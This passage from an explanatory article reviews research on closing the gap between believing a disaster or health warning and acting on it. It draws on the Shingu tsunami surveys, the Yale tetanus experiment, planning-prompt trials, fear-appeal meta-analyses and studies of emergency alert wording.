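# Interventions that move people from believing a warning to acting on it

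## Why people who believe a warning often do not act

A warning is a message that a hazard is approaching, usually with guidance on what to do. Protective action is anything a person or institution does to reduce the harm, such as evacuating, sheltering, vaccinating or releasing funds. Social scientists have studied how people move from warning to action since the 1950s, mostly in floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and industrial accidents. They have repeatedly found people who heard the warning, accepted that the danger was real and carried on as before. When people say they will act but don't, psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap.

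### Shingu City, 30 July 2025

At 08:24 on 30 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, some 2,800 km from Shingu, a small city on Japan's Pacific coast. Residents of Shingu felt no marked shaking and learned of the danger only from official messages and from each other. Officials issued a tsunami advisory at 08:37, a tsunami warning at 09:40 and an evacuation order at 10:51. The government expected waves of up to 3 metres, according to *Press Conference by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru Regarding the Tsunami* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025).

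That autumn, Hasegawa and Takabatake asked residents what they had done (*Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, 2026). Of the 283 people who gave valid answers, 52 (18%) had evacuated. The rate was 31% among those who thought they were inside the flood zone on the city's hazard map and 11% among those who thought they were outside it. Among those who stayed, 32%, or roughly 74 people, had considered leaving, more than the number who left. The most common reasons for staying were thinking they were safe where they were (54%) and work (24%).

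The other 82% should not be counted as failures, because many of them were outside the zone and the hazard map assumes a 14-metre tsunami from a much nearer earthquake. The wave that reached Shingu was about 0.5 metres high. The highest in Japan was 1.3 metres, at Kuji in the north-east, according to the government account in The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Lifts All Tsunami Advisories Issued After Kamchatka Earthquake*. Leaving also carried risks. The Nation's *Tsunamis observed in Japan after Kamchatka Quake* reports that a 58-year-old woman in Kumano, in the neighbouring prefecture of Mie, died when her car went off a cliff, shortly after she had contacted her family to suggest evacuating to higher ground. People who reached an official site might not find water there, since about 60% of the sites in tsunami areas held no stockpiles, according to a later Cabinet Office survey in Jiji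 Press' *60 Pct of Tsunami Evacuation Sites Have No Stockpiles* (2025).

Nobody in Shingu knew at 09:40 that the wave would be only half a metre, so anyone who stayed on low ground despite the 3-metre forecast took a risk.

The survey had a low response rate (about 17%), under-represented older people, and relied on respondents' memories of a morning three months earlier. But a larger survey, reported in Ohtomo and Kimura's *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, gives a similar figure. It covered 1,155 adults who had been within 4 km of the coast in the warning areas. During the warning, 17% evacuated, 41% deliberately stayed where they were and 41% did nothing in particular. Many in the last group had thought it would "probably be fine this time". Ohtomo and Kimura attribute this to optimism and a preference for the status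 quo. They may be right, but the guess was correct for most people, and a survey two months later cannot easily distinguish a bias from a reasonable judgement, or from an excuse that came to mind afterwards.

Neither survey gives separate results for the people who believed the warning. Some of those who stayed may have doubted it or not thought it applied to them, and those problems have different remedies.

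### From warning to action

Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, break the process into six steps. A person has to receive the warning, understand it, believe it, think it applies to them, decide what to do, and do it. The paper is about nuclear power plant accidents but draws on research into many hazards. People can fail to complete any of the steps. For example, air conditioning can drown out a siren. Some listeners may take a 50% chance to mean near certainty, and others may take it to mean rather unlikely. A resident may believe that a flood is coming but assume it will stop at the next street.

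Surveys show that warnings fail at different steps. *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication* (Bradley, McFarland and Clarke, 2014) describes a study of Mauritius during the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Only 42% of respondents had heard the warning by the time the wave effects ended. Of those who heard it, 64% went on with their normal business, 25% took steps to protect themselves and 15% went to the shore to watch. So only about one respondent in ten (25% of 42%) both heard the warning and acted on it. In Gloucestershire, England, after floods had cut off the water supply, 89% of respondents had received the advice not to drink tap water, but only 23% knew the correct action. Many boiled the water, though the notice had not said that boiling would make it safe.

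Small losses at each step add up. If 90% of people got through each of the six steps, and the steps were independent, only 53% would act (0.9 multiplied by itself six times). Perfecting any single step would raise that only to 59%. An intervention could therefore persuade every doubter and still increase the share of people who leave by only six percentage points.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. The share of people who act would be 90% if the same tenth of the population failed at every step, but only 40% if a different tenth failed at each. Mileti and Peek give reason to expect overlap, because the same circumstances affect several steps. On a sunny day, when the neighbours are staying put, a flood warning is harder to believe, take personally and act on. People also start the sequence again with each new message, so someone who ignores the first warning may leave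 at the third. In Shingu, people left between 08:45 and noon.

Some people who believe a warning and seem not to act are only slow to act. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes an almost universal delay between alert and action and gives three causes. People seek confirmation from others, which researchers call milling. They wait until the family is together, including children and often pets. They also need time to pack, fill the car's tank or secure the house. Most of this delay is harmless when the warning comes long before the hazard, but when a tsunami is ten minutes away, it can be as dangerous as not believing the warning.

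People who act on a warning can also stop too soon. Among the Shingu evacuees, 37% went home because they thought the tsunami would no longer come, and 13% because others around them were ending their evacuation.

### What counts as evidence that people acted

Research on closing the gap between believing a warning and acting on it varies widely in quality, and much of that depends on the setting in which people responded. In hypothetical scenarios, people read an invented warning and state what they would do. Researchers can assign different texts at random, which makes for a clean comparison, but participants are not frightened and do not have to leave work. Surveys after an event cover responses to real danger, but they rely on memory and lack a comparable group that received a different warning. Field trials give different people different messages or help in ordinary life, ideally at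 random, and are the best guide to cause and effect.

Studies also differ in the outcomes they record. An intention is the weakest outcome, a self-report of past behaviour is better, and observed behaviour, such as a headcount at a shelter or an entry in a vaccination register, is best. A study can have a strong design and a weak outcome measure, or the reverse. For example, a randomised field trial may measure its outcome with a questionnaire. In a tsunami drill, researchers can observe behaviour directly, but the participants know that no wave is coming.

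People's stated intentions can be a misleading guide to what they will do. An Australian telephone study from 2008, which Bradley and colleagues include, asked respondents whether they would isolate themselves if told to during an influenza pandemic. Before hearing a short script about pandemic influenza, 94.1% said they would; afterwards, 97.5% said so. There was no pandemic at the time, so respondents could agree without having to isolate, and so many were already willing that the figure had little room to rise.

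Scenario experiments may also favour some warnings over others. *Point-by-point response to the reviews*, which discusses impact-based warnings (those that describe likely consequences as well as the hazard), argued that hypothetical surveys make people think more analytically and so overstate the effect of the more informative text. *Do intentions indicate actual behaviour?* (2020) compared a Swiss field trial with a nearly identical scenario experiment and found no significant evidence that the effect of warning type depended on the method. This gives some support for using scenarios to choose between two texts, but not for using them to predict how many people will act.

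### What two reviews of the evidence found

Studies in this literature often report results as an odds ratio (OR) or a standardized mean difference (SMD). The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If 60 of 100 trained households store water and 40 of 100 untrained households do, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the odds ratio is 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds. Researchers use the SMD for scores on a scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If trained households average 10 points on a checklist, untrained households average 8, and the standard deviation is 4, the SMD is 0.5.

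The 2024 meta-analysis by Amberson and colleagues applied these measures to interventions meant to prepare households for disaster, such as classes, counselling, games and supply kits. It covers 17 studies with 6,149 participants. Where trials could be combined, the results for the main outcomes were these:

| Outcome | Randomised trials pooled | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness behaviours | 6 | SMD 0.53 | 0.16 to 0.91 |
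| Supplies | 2 | OR 6.12 | 0.13 to 284.37 |
| Knowledge | 4 | SMD 0.96 | −0.15 to 2.08 |

The interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for behaviours excludes zero, so there was probably some benefit. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.53 means the average participant did better than about 70% of the comparison group.

For supplies, the interval is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. In a town where half the households already have supplies, an odds ratio of 0.13 would mean that the intervention cut that share to about 12%, while an odds ratio of 284 would mean that it raised the share to more than 99%. The pooled data came from two trials with a total of 403 people, one showing a large effect and the other none. "No detectable effect" here means that the effect is unknown, and it is not evidence that the interventions fail. The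 effect on knowledge is also uncertain, and its central estimate is larger than the one for behaviour. The intervals therefore don't justify concluding that these programmes change what people do without teaching them anything.

The average effect on behaviour, 0.53, describes none of the six trials well, because three found no effect and three found effects of 0.91 to 0.95. Much of the data was self-reported. Six of the 17 studies concerned safety planning for domestic and gender-based violence, which has much in common with disaster planning (a packed bag, a way to call for help) but is a different situation. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Results were more consistent for some small, definite tasks. For example, the odds of having a written communication plan were 2.77 times as high after an intervention (1.91 to 4.01), though mostly among pregnant women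 and women facing partner violence.

The evidence so far concerns preparation when no disaster is under way. A review by Bradley and colleagues also covered warnings and public advice during disasters. It included 27 studies, of which one randomised individuals and one randomised groups. The individual trial, among Latino residents of Los Angeles County, compared discussion groups with written information. Scores on a self-reported preparedness checklist rose from 38% to 76% with discussion and from 29% to 52% with the written material. Many participants dropped out, especially from the discussion groups, so the advantage of discussion may be overstated. The later meta-analysis also includes this trial, so the two reviews are not fully separate evidence.

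Most of the other studies compared people before and after a campaign, or asked them afterward to recall what they had done. During the 2007 San Diego wildfires, 80% of those who received an automated evacuation call left, but only 66% of recipients gave the call as their reason. In Hong Kong, older people who received tailored telephone advice during the 2003 SARS epidemic reported less handwashing and mask-wearing a week later. Bradley and colleagues describe this as a possible harm, but they also note that the epidemic was fading and that there was no control group. If the same calls had gone out while fear was rising, the researchers might have reported a success.

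People who know how to protect themselves may do so only briefly. After floods in Haiti, 78 of 100 families answered every question about a water-treatment powder correctly, but only 22 had treated water in the house when interviewers visited. The researchers suspected this was because the families had received sample sachets and nobody had told them where to get more.

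## The tetanus leaflet experiment and the effect of a specific plan

At Yale in the 1960s, students could get a free tetanus injection at the university health centre, so a student who agreed that tetanus was dangerous had little reason not to go. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) tried to get students there by varying how frightening the reading material was and whether it recommended the injection in general terms or came with a specific plan for getting it.

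### Nine injections

The low-fear leaflet described the disease dispassionately, according to Anecdote's *Tetanus icky not so sticky*, a podcast episode retelling the story from Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point*. The high-fear leaflet had dramatic descriptions and photographs of urinary catheters and tracheotomy scars. Students in the specific-plan groups also got a campus map with the health centre circled and a list of the times it gave injections. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein add that the researchers asked these students to look at their weekly schedules, choose a time and work out a route. One further group received only the plan, and another received neither the plan nor any frightening material.

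Students who had read frightening material viewed the injection more favorably and stated stronger intentions to get it, but the number who got it followed a different pattern. *CTA vs. Not Chi-Square* (Yarnold, 2016) gives the counts from a 1967 chapter by Leventhal. The first two rows combine the high-fear and low-fear leaflets.

| What students received | Students | Got the injection | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
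| Fear leaflet and specific plan | 29 | 8 | 27.6% |
| Fear leaflet only | 30 | 1 | 3.3% |
| Specific plan only | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Among students who had read a fear leaflet, the plan raised vaccination by 24 percentage points. It made no difference which leaflet they had read, and according to the podcast, the vaccinated students were split evenly between the two. But every student who got vaccinated had read one of the leaflets, so Leventhal and colleagues concluded that some fear was necessary and that a plan alone was not enough.

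This famous result depends on just nine students who got the injection. The 95% interval for the 24-point difference is roughly 6 to 43 points. If two of the eight students in the top row had skipped the injection, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). There is even less evidence on fear without a plan, where one student in 30 got the injection, compared with none in 60.

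Popular accounts oversimplify the result. The podcast presents two experiments in sequence, a failure and then a success once Leventhal added the map, and leaves out the groups that read nothing frightening, so a listener would conclude that fear is irrelevant. Yarnold reanalyses the table, finds that fear was a better predictor than the plan, and concludes that this refutes Leventhal's claim that fear does not affect behaviour. But Leventhal was comparing levels of fear, the gruesome leaflet against the mild one, and the 1965 abstract already states that some arousal was needed. Yarnold is right that the counts are too small for the chi-square test Leventhal used. Both readings of the table support much the same conclusion, that students went for the shot when they had a reason to go and knew how they would do it.

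A similar experiment at two Californian universities gives some support to part of this. *Obtaining Optimal Attendance at Mass Immunization Programs* (Hingson, 1974) reports that Radelfinger used frightening messages to promote tetanus injections. Students who received them said they were more willing to have the injection but were not significantly more likely to get it. So few students in any group got the injection that Hingson calls the results suggestive at best.

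### Why a plan might work

The Yale plan combined practical information with an act of planning. The map might have worked simply because students did not know where or when to go. People often lack this kind of information. Hingson describes a survey during one American city's immunisation campaign in which 74% of respondents did not know exactly where the centres were. Guidance in an emergency alert supplies the same kind of information at shorter notice.

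Psychologists have been more interested in the planning. In the 1990s Peter Gollwitzer coined the term "implementation intention" for a plan of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". An ordinary intention, such as "I will get vaccinated this month", states a goal but not when to start. With an implementation intention, the person chooses the moment in advance. In Gollwitzer's account, naming the cue helps the person notice it when it appears, and tying an action to it lets them start that action with little further thought, because they already made the decision when they had time to do so.

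Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond good intentions*, also describe a simpler mechanism. People who have scheduled a task are more likely to do it, and a plan helps them remember it at the right time. Remembering matters a great deal for a flu injection but hardly at all for a wildfire, because people who can see the smoke don't need a reminder. If plans help in an evacuation, they will do so mainly by settling the decision beforehand. Without a plan, families under a warning tend to reconsider every few minutes whether the danger is bad enough to leave, and to decide each time, with the neighbours still at home, that it isn't quite.

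Consider a household in a valley that burns every decade or so. A badly formed plan would be:

> If the fire gets close, we'll leave early.

"Close" is a judgement, and the family would have to make it at the worst possible time. Two adults may disagree about it. The plan also names no destination, no route and no first action, so even a family that agrees it is time to go still has everything to decide. A better plan would be:

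> If the county issues an evacuation warning for our zone, or I can see flames from the back door, I will put the dog and the packed bag in the car and drive south on the valley road to my sister's house.

Anyone in the house can tell whether either cue has occurred. The second cue covers a power cut or a warning that never arrives. The action begins with something a frightened person can do straight away. The plan still needs a second line for when the valley road is closed, since a family that follows a fixed route without looking could drive into the fire. Emergency agencies set similar triggers for evacuation orders and relief money.

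A plan like this doesn't help someone who sees no reason to act. In the Yale experiment, 30 students received the plan without the leaflet, and none of them went for a tetanus shot. This suggests that during the tsunami warning in Shingu, a plan would have been more useful to the 74 or so residents who thought about leaving but stayed than to those who were sure they were safe where they were.

### From 24 percentage points to one

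Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, pooled 94 tests and found that making a plan improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. That puts the average person with a plan ahead of roughly 74% of those without one. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The when and how of planning*, pooled 642 tests and found average effects of 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans had larger effects when they had a true if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people cared about the goal. The larger effect among people who cared about the goal fits the Yale result.

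These are respectable effects, but many of the studies were small, and some used laboratory tasks or self-reported behaviour. A city deciding whether to print a planning form needs to know how many more people will turn up.

Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) came closer to answering that in *Using implementation intentions prompts to enhance influenza vaccination rates*. A large American firm offered its employees free flu injections at work, and every employee in the trial received a letter listing the times and places. Some letters, chosen at random, also had a space to write down the date the employee planned to go, and others had a space for a date and a time. Since everyone had the same practical information, any difference between the groups came from the prompt to plan. The Yale experiment could not separate the effect of planning from that of the information. The researchers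 measured attendance at the clinic, so they did not have to rely on employees' own reports.

A second trial used a similar prompt for colonoscopy, an unpleasant examination that people tend to put off. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2012), in *Following through on Good Intentions*, asked employees to write down the appointment date and the doctor's name, then followed them for seven months. Next to the Yale experiment, the results look like this:

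| Trial and prompt | Without plan | With plan | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetanus, map and plan (fear leaflet in both groups) | 3.3% | 27.6% | 24.3 |
| Flu, date only | 33.1% | 34.6% | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Flu, date and time | 33.1% | 37.3% | 4.2 |
| Colonoscopy, date and doctor | 6.2% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

The flu trial's 4.2-point increase means about one extra vaccination for every 24 letters, a good result for adding a blank line to a letter the firm was already sending. Milkman and colleagues estimate that the colonoscopy prompt, which also cost almost nothing, had the effect expected from increasing insurance cover by a tenth of the procedure's cost. The prompt worked best for the groups most likely to forget, which again suggests that it works by helping people remember and makes the result harder to apply to an evacuation.

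Even so, more than 60% of the employees who received the most effective flu prompt did not get vaccinated at the clinics. Some may have been vaccinated elsewhere and some did not want the injection, and a planning prompt does little for either group.

Other trials have found no effect. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, asked members of a private gym to choose the days and times at which they would exercise over the next two weeks. A comparison group recorded their past exercise instead. The trial had 877 participants, enough to detect a modest benefit, but showed none. This may be because exercise has to be repeated, whereas a vaccination happens once. Evacuation is closer to vaccination in this respect.

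Published trials probably also overstate how well this kind of intervention works. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, forms and reminders for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small trial reaches significance only if its estimate is large, so small studies make the problem worse. Most of the rest of the gap came from differences in the nudges themselves.

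The comparison covers many kinds of nudges, so 1.4 points is not an estimate for if-then plans. But the Yale experiment was small and its result striking, and the analysis gives reason to be wary of such studies. The experiment would probably be much less famous if six students had gone instead of eight. It is more sensible to expect one to four points than 24 from a planning prompt sent to the general public.

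### What fear adds

Frightening people is an older idea than helping them plan, and researchers have argued about it since the 1950s. In an early experiment, Janis and Feshbach showed high school students material about tooth decay that varied in how gruesome it was. A week later, the students who had seen the mildest version reported following the advice most closely. This led to the theory that moderate fear motivates people, while strong fear makes them avoid the message or decide it does not apply to them. A rival theory predicted that more fear would produce more change.

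Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants to settle this and related disputes. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. To compare moderate with high fear, they used only studies that had tested several levels side by side, because researchers may differ on what counts as "moderate". They found no support for the idea that high fear works less well than moderate fear, and only partial support for the idea that it works better. Hingson reports that Leventhal's tetanus work had similarly led him to doubt that more fear helped once it had passed an adequate threshold.

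An effect of 0.29 is small, though the publicity made it sound larger. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, says that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". That is hard to reconcile with 0.29, which by the usual conversion corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7 and would raise a 30% rate to about 42%. Even this is a generous forecast of action, because the combined measure includes attitudes, and in the tetanus experiment fear changed students' attitudes much more easily than their behavior.

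There is little evidence on behaviour alone. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included one estimate of fear's effect on behaviour, based on eight studies, that was indistinguishable from zero (0.11). *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review, still recommends more studies of actual uptake.

According to most theories, fear works only if the message also offers a way to avoid the danger. They distinguish two kinds of efficacy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works ("the vaccine prevents tetanus"), and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out ("the clinic is on your way to class"). Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were more effective when they included an efficacy statement of either kind, but that those without one did not backfire on average. Fear appeals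 also worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, and the same difference appears in the planning trials.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of efficacy across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had more effect when they explained that the recommended action works. Telling people that they could do it, or how, made no detectable difference. This seems to contradict the Yale experiment, in which practical instructions made nearly all the difference among frightened students. The reason may be that Bigsby and Albarracín combined intentions with behaviour. The Yale plan changed what students did but did not change their intentions, and an analysis that mixes the two could easily miss such an effect.

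A smaller experiment shows the same limitation. In *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) added practical advice, such as how to judge a serving of vegetables or do a squat, to the descriptions of illness in a Red Cross course on preventing chronic disease. Among 230 participants in Mexico and Chile, those who received the advice did not differ significantly from the rest in their intention to change. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect, and it did not measure whether participants later changed their habits.

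Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but their result is an average over many messages, and individual ones can still backfire. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a review of vaccination psychology, cites an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues with American parents. Parents who saw pictures of children with measles, mumps or rubella became more frightened, but partly of vaccines, and were more likely to say that vaccines cause autism.

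There is little reason to add more fear when people already believe a warning. Hingson argued in 1974 that when a population already feels at risk, a campaign gains little by making it more anxious and may gain more by explaining how to get the injection. Fear is more useful for people who think the danger is remote or will only affect others, but a household that has just received an evacuation order should not need frightening photographs to take the danger seriously.

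### If-then plans for disasters

No published trial appears to have tested whether if-then plans make people evacuate, shelter or get ready for a disaster. Some of the preparedness programmes in the 2024 meta-analysis by Amberson and colleagues got more households to write a communication plan, but the plan was the outcome measured. Nobody checked whether households with a plan acted differently in an emergency.

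The vaccination trials are an uncertain guide to evacuation planning. An employee who writes "Tuesday at 10" knows that the time will come, probably within weeks. A household with a wildfire plan may wait fifteen years to use it, and by then the plan may be out of date, for example because the relative they meant to stay with has moved. A clinic visit also involves one person, while families usually evacuate together, and one reluctant member can delay everyone. On the other hand, a person under an evacuation order has a far stronger motive than an employee offered a flu shot, and motivation is one of the conditions under which plans have worked best. It is unclear whether this stronger motive outweighs the other differences.

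A trial would be fairly cheap to set up. A fire service that already sends households a brochure each spring could print an if-then form in a random half of the brochures and compare departure times after the next evacuation order. But because about half of households leave anyway, researchers would need roughly 2,500 households under an order in each group to detect a four-point difference reliably. Few single fires threaten that many, so several districts would have to agree on the same form and keep their records for years.

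## What an emergency alert on a phone should say

A family that plans to leave "if the county issues an evacuation warning for our zone" needs the county to send a warning they can recognise. American officials can do this with a Wireless Emergency Alert, a short text sent to compatible mobile phones in an area the officials choose. The alerts were originally limited to 90 characters, but the Federal Communications Commission later required phone companies to support alerts of up to 360.

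### Five contents and five qualities

Mileti and Sorensen set out the standard advice in a 1990 review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They recommended that every warning contain:

- the source (who is sending it)
- the hazard, including what it can do to people and buildings
- the location
- the time, both of the hazard and of the action people should take
- guidance on what to do

According to the summary of the review in *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020), each of these should also be specific, consistent, accurate, certain and clear. "There is a fire in Alder County" may be accurate, but it isn't specific if the county is 60 miles wide. "Shelter in place" is unclear to anyone who doesn't know the phrase. A message is inconsistent if its map and text show different areas, and it lacks certainty if the writer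 hedges the instruction ("residents may wish to consider leaving").

A warning that includes all five kinds of content should be easier for people to understand, believe and apply to themselves. It should also give them less reason to mill, since people who mill are often looking for facts the sender left out.

Few American alerts meet this standard. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, found that only 8.5% of the alerts they studied from 2012 to 2022 were complete. A presentation by Olson, also titled *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, breaks down the 6,080 messages:

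| Content | 90-character alerts | 360-character alerts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 81.2% | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Name of hazard | 70.3% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| Guidance | 64.0% | 88.0% | 71.4% |
| Time | 32.8% | 53.5% | 39.2% |
| Source | 26.6% | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| All five | 2.9% | 21.1% | 8.5% |

The count excludes alerts from the National Weather Service, missing-person alerts, tests, updates and messages in Spanish, so it mostly covers what other authorities write. The figure for all alerts Americans received could differ. The extra room in longer alerts helped, but nearly four in five of them were still incomplete.

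Training may be part of the reason. *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025), written testimony to a congressional subcommittee, explains that only one person in each jurisdiction has to take the two-hour online course and show that they can send a message, and nobody has to show that they can write one. Officials can send the words "Test, Test, Test" for the monthly proficiency test.

### From 87 characters to 357

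Here is an invented alert of the older kind, 87 characters long:

> Wildfire in your area. Level 3 evacuation in effect. Check local media for information.

A complete version takes 357:

> Alder County Sheriff: WILDFIRE at Mill Creek moving south toward Alder. It may reach homes north of Bridge St by 4 PM today. Fire can kill people and cut off roads. If you are north of Bridge St, LEAVE NOW. Drive south on Valley Rd to Alder High School. Do not stay to pack. If Valley Rd is blocked, take Ridge Rd. No car? Call 555-0142. Updates on 98.5 FM.

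The sheriff's name gives residents a reason to believe the message and someone to check it with. A trusted sender may or may not also change what people do.

Both versions name the fire, which some real alerts fail to do. A post on PreventionWeb describes an Oklahoma wildfire that prompted a warning about hazardous materials instead of fire. *The impact of hazard naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2025) reports an experiment in which naming the hazard and its cues improved understanding. For wildfires, it also made people more confident that they could act when the recommended actions seemed difficult.

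The alert names Bridge Street instead of saying "your area", a phrase that Olson grouped with giving no location at all. Residents know which side of the street they live on, so they don't have to guess whether the warning applies to them. People to the south can also see that nobody has told them to leave, which may keep Valley Road clearer for those who have to.

The time is harder to write well. Some residents will read "by 4 PM" as permission to stay until 3:45, so the alert also includes "LEAVE NOW". The alert needs "may" to describe when the fire will arrive, because nobody can be sure of that. The instruction omits "may" because a sheriff can be certain that people should go even when uncertain about the fire.

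The largest addition is the guidance. "Level 3" means "evacuate" to an emergency manager, but a resident may never have learned the scale, and the next county may use a different one. *Ember Alerts* (Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues, 2023) found that American wildfire alerts used inconsistent terms for evacuation, both within and between states. Sutton lists some of the variants: levels 1 to 3, "Ready, Set, Go", voluntary and mandatory evacuation, and evacuation warning and order.

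"Warning" and "order" are especially easy to confuse. A "warning" means prepare to leave, and an "order" means leave now. In the 2025 study *Burning Doubts*, Walpole and colleagues tested whether people knew the difference, and Sutton reports that a significant portion could not match the terms to the actions. The study does not tell us how many people would have stayed in a real fire. But someone who thinks an order means "get ready" could believe the alert and still not leave in time.

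The rewritten guidance also gives a route, a destination and a phone number for people without a car, much as the tetanus leaflet's map showed students where to go. The sheriff's office can't write this guidance without knowing where the fire is heading and whether the school is open. It may not know either early in an emergency, and waiting for every detail before sending the alert could lose more time than a complete message saves.

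Templates reduce how much has to be written for each alert. The example in Fire Adapted Network's *Planning for Wildfire* has 228 characters of fixed text, which leaves 132 of the 360 characters for local details. Sutton and her colleagues have also written a "Warning Lexicon" of ready-made text for 48 hazards and built free software that uses it.

### What the experiments measured

Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, tested whether longer messages reduce milling, which means searching for more information and confirming a warning before acting on it. People who read longer messages were less inclined to mill. The researchers conclude that longer messages therefore shorten the delay before people act. This is plausible, but they measured people's intention to mill and did not time anyone leaving.

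*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of message: an incomplete one of the sort agencies now send, a complete one of the same sort, and one written with the Warning Lexicon. In the study, 973 New Yorkers each read about one of five hazards: a blackout, an infectious disease, a police incident, heavy snow or a chemical release (Sutton, 2025, *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*). The Lexicon messages did best on understanding, belief that something serious was happening, and self-efficacy (people's confidence that they could act).

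The three kinds of message did not differ in their effect on whether people thought the warning applied to them, whether they could decide what to do, or how much they wanted to look for more information. These are the outcomes closest to action, so the gain in self-efficacy is the most relevant result for people who already believe a warning. The experiment did not test whether greater self-efficacy leads people to act. The lack of difference in information seeking also does not fit easily with Wood and colleagues' finding on milling.

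The messages differed in their advice as well as their completeness. For the police incident, one message advised people to stay inside and lock their doors, while the other two advised them to avoid the area. Avoiding a street corner may feel easier than hiding from a gunman, so the advice itself could explain some of the difference in confidence. Sutton reports that the Lexicon messages also did better in a replication with 1,676 people in five other cities, which makes a chance result less likely. She helped to create the Lexicon and runs a consultancy that trains agencies in alerting, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

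Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026), in *Content Mapping*, removed one of the five contents at a time from messages about a wildfire and a chemical release. They measured readers' understanding, belief, sense of personal risk, ability to decide, confidence, information seeking and trust in the sender, but did not observe whether readers acted. The effect of an omission depended on which content was missing and on the hazard, so an official who runs out of room can't assume that what is safe to cut from a wildfire alert is also safe to cut from an alert about a chemical release.

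A complete all-clear message may help people decide what to do when an emergency ends. In an experiment by Walpole and colleagues that Sutton summarises, people who read one were better able to decide what to do and less inclined to look for more information. A complete message states that the area is safe and that people may return, so they don't have to work out from "Shelter in place orders lifted" whether the danger has passed. In Shingu, such a message could have spared evacuees from judging for themselves when it was safe to go home.

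*Wireless Emergency Alert messages* (Kim, Martel and colleagues, 2019) came closer to measuring action by simulating an active shooter and an explosion on a college campus. Only about one in five people who received the alert took immediate protective action. Nobody was in real danger, so the rate in an actual shooting could be much higher. Still, the result is a reminder that people can understand a message well without acting on it.

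### Do descriptions of damage make people act?

Weather services have put a lot of effort into impact-based warnings. A standard wind warning gives the expected gust speed. An impact-based one adds that the gusts may bring down large branches or damage roofs, because many people do not know what a gust of 100 km/h does.

Philippe Weyrich and colleagues first tested the idea with an imaginary thunderstorm, in an experiment reported in his thesis, *To act or not to act* (Weyrich, 2020). Participants in German-speaking Switzerland imagined walking in the Jura foothills on a Sunday afternoon when a warning appeared on their phones. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the warning, with or without a description of impacts and with or without guidance, and analysed 1,121 responses. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree).

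| Version | Would break off the hike | Knew how to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| With guidance | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| With impacts | 4.01 | 3.95 |
| With both | 4.22 | 4.26 |

Guidance did more than impact text to teach people how to respond. Impact text did slightly more to strengthen their intention to stop, but neither alone changed that score by more than 0.15 points. Combining them produced the clearest gain. Among people who had guidance, adding impact text raised the intention to stop from 3.95 to 4.22 (p = 0.005).

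Other scenario studies had different results. Potter and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, gave 1,364 New Zealanders either an ordinary or an impact-based warning of strong winds. Those who read about impacts felt more threatened and understood the consequences better, but did not intend to do more in response.

The Swiss group then ran a trial with real wind warnings. Between December 2018 and February 2019, users of the weather app Wetter-Alarm received warnings with or without impact text, at random. A link in each warning led to a short survey. After dropping about 600 people who reported the wrong severity level, Weyrich and colleagues analysed 2,615 responses. They asked about behaviour only if respondents said the weather would put them at risk or disrupt their day, which 1,426 did. Of these, 35% had already adapted their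 activities, 26% had cancelled them or taken other protective measures, 30% still planned to do one or the other, and 9% were changing nothing.

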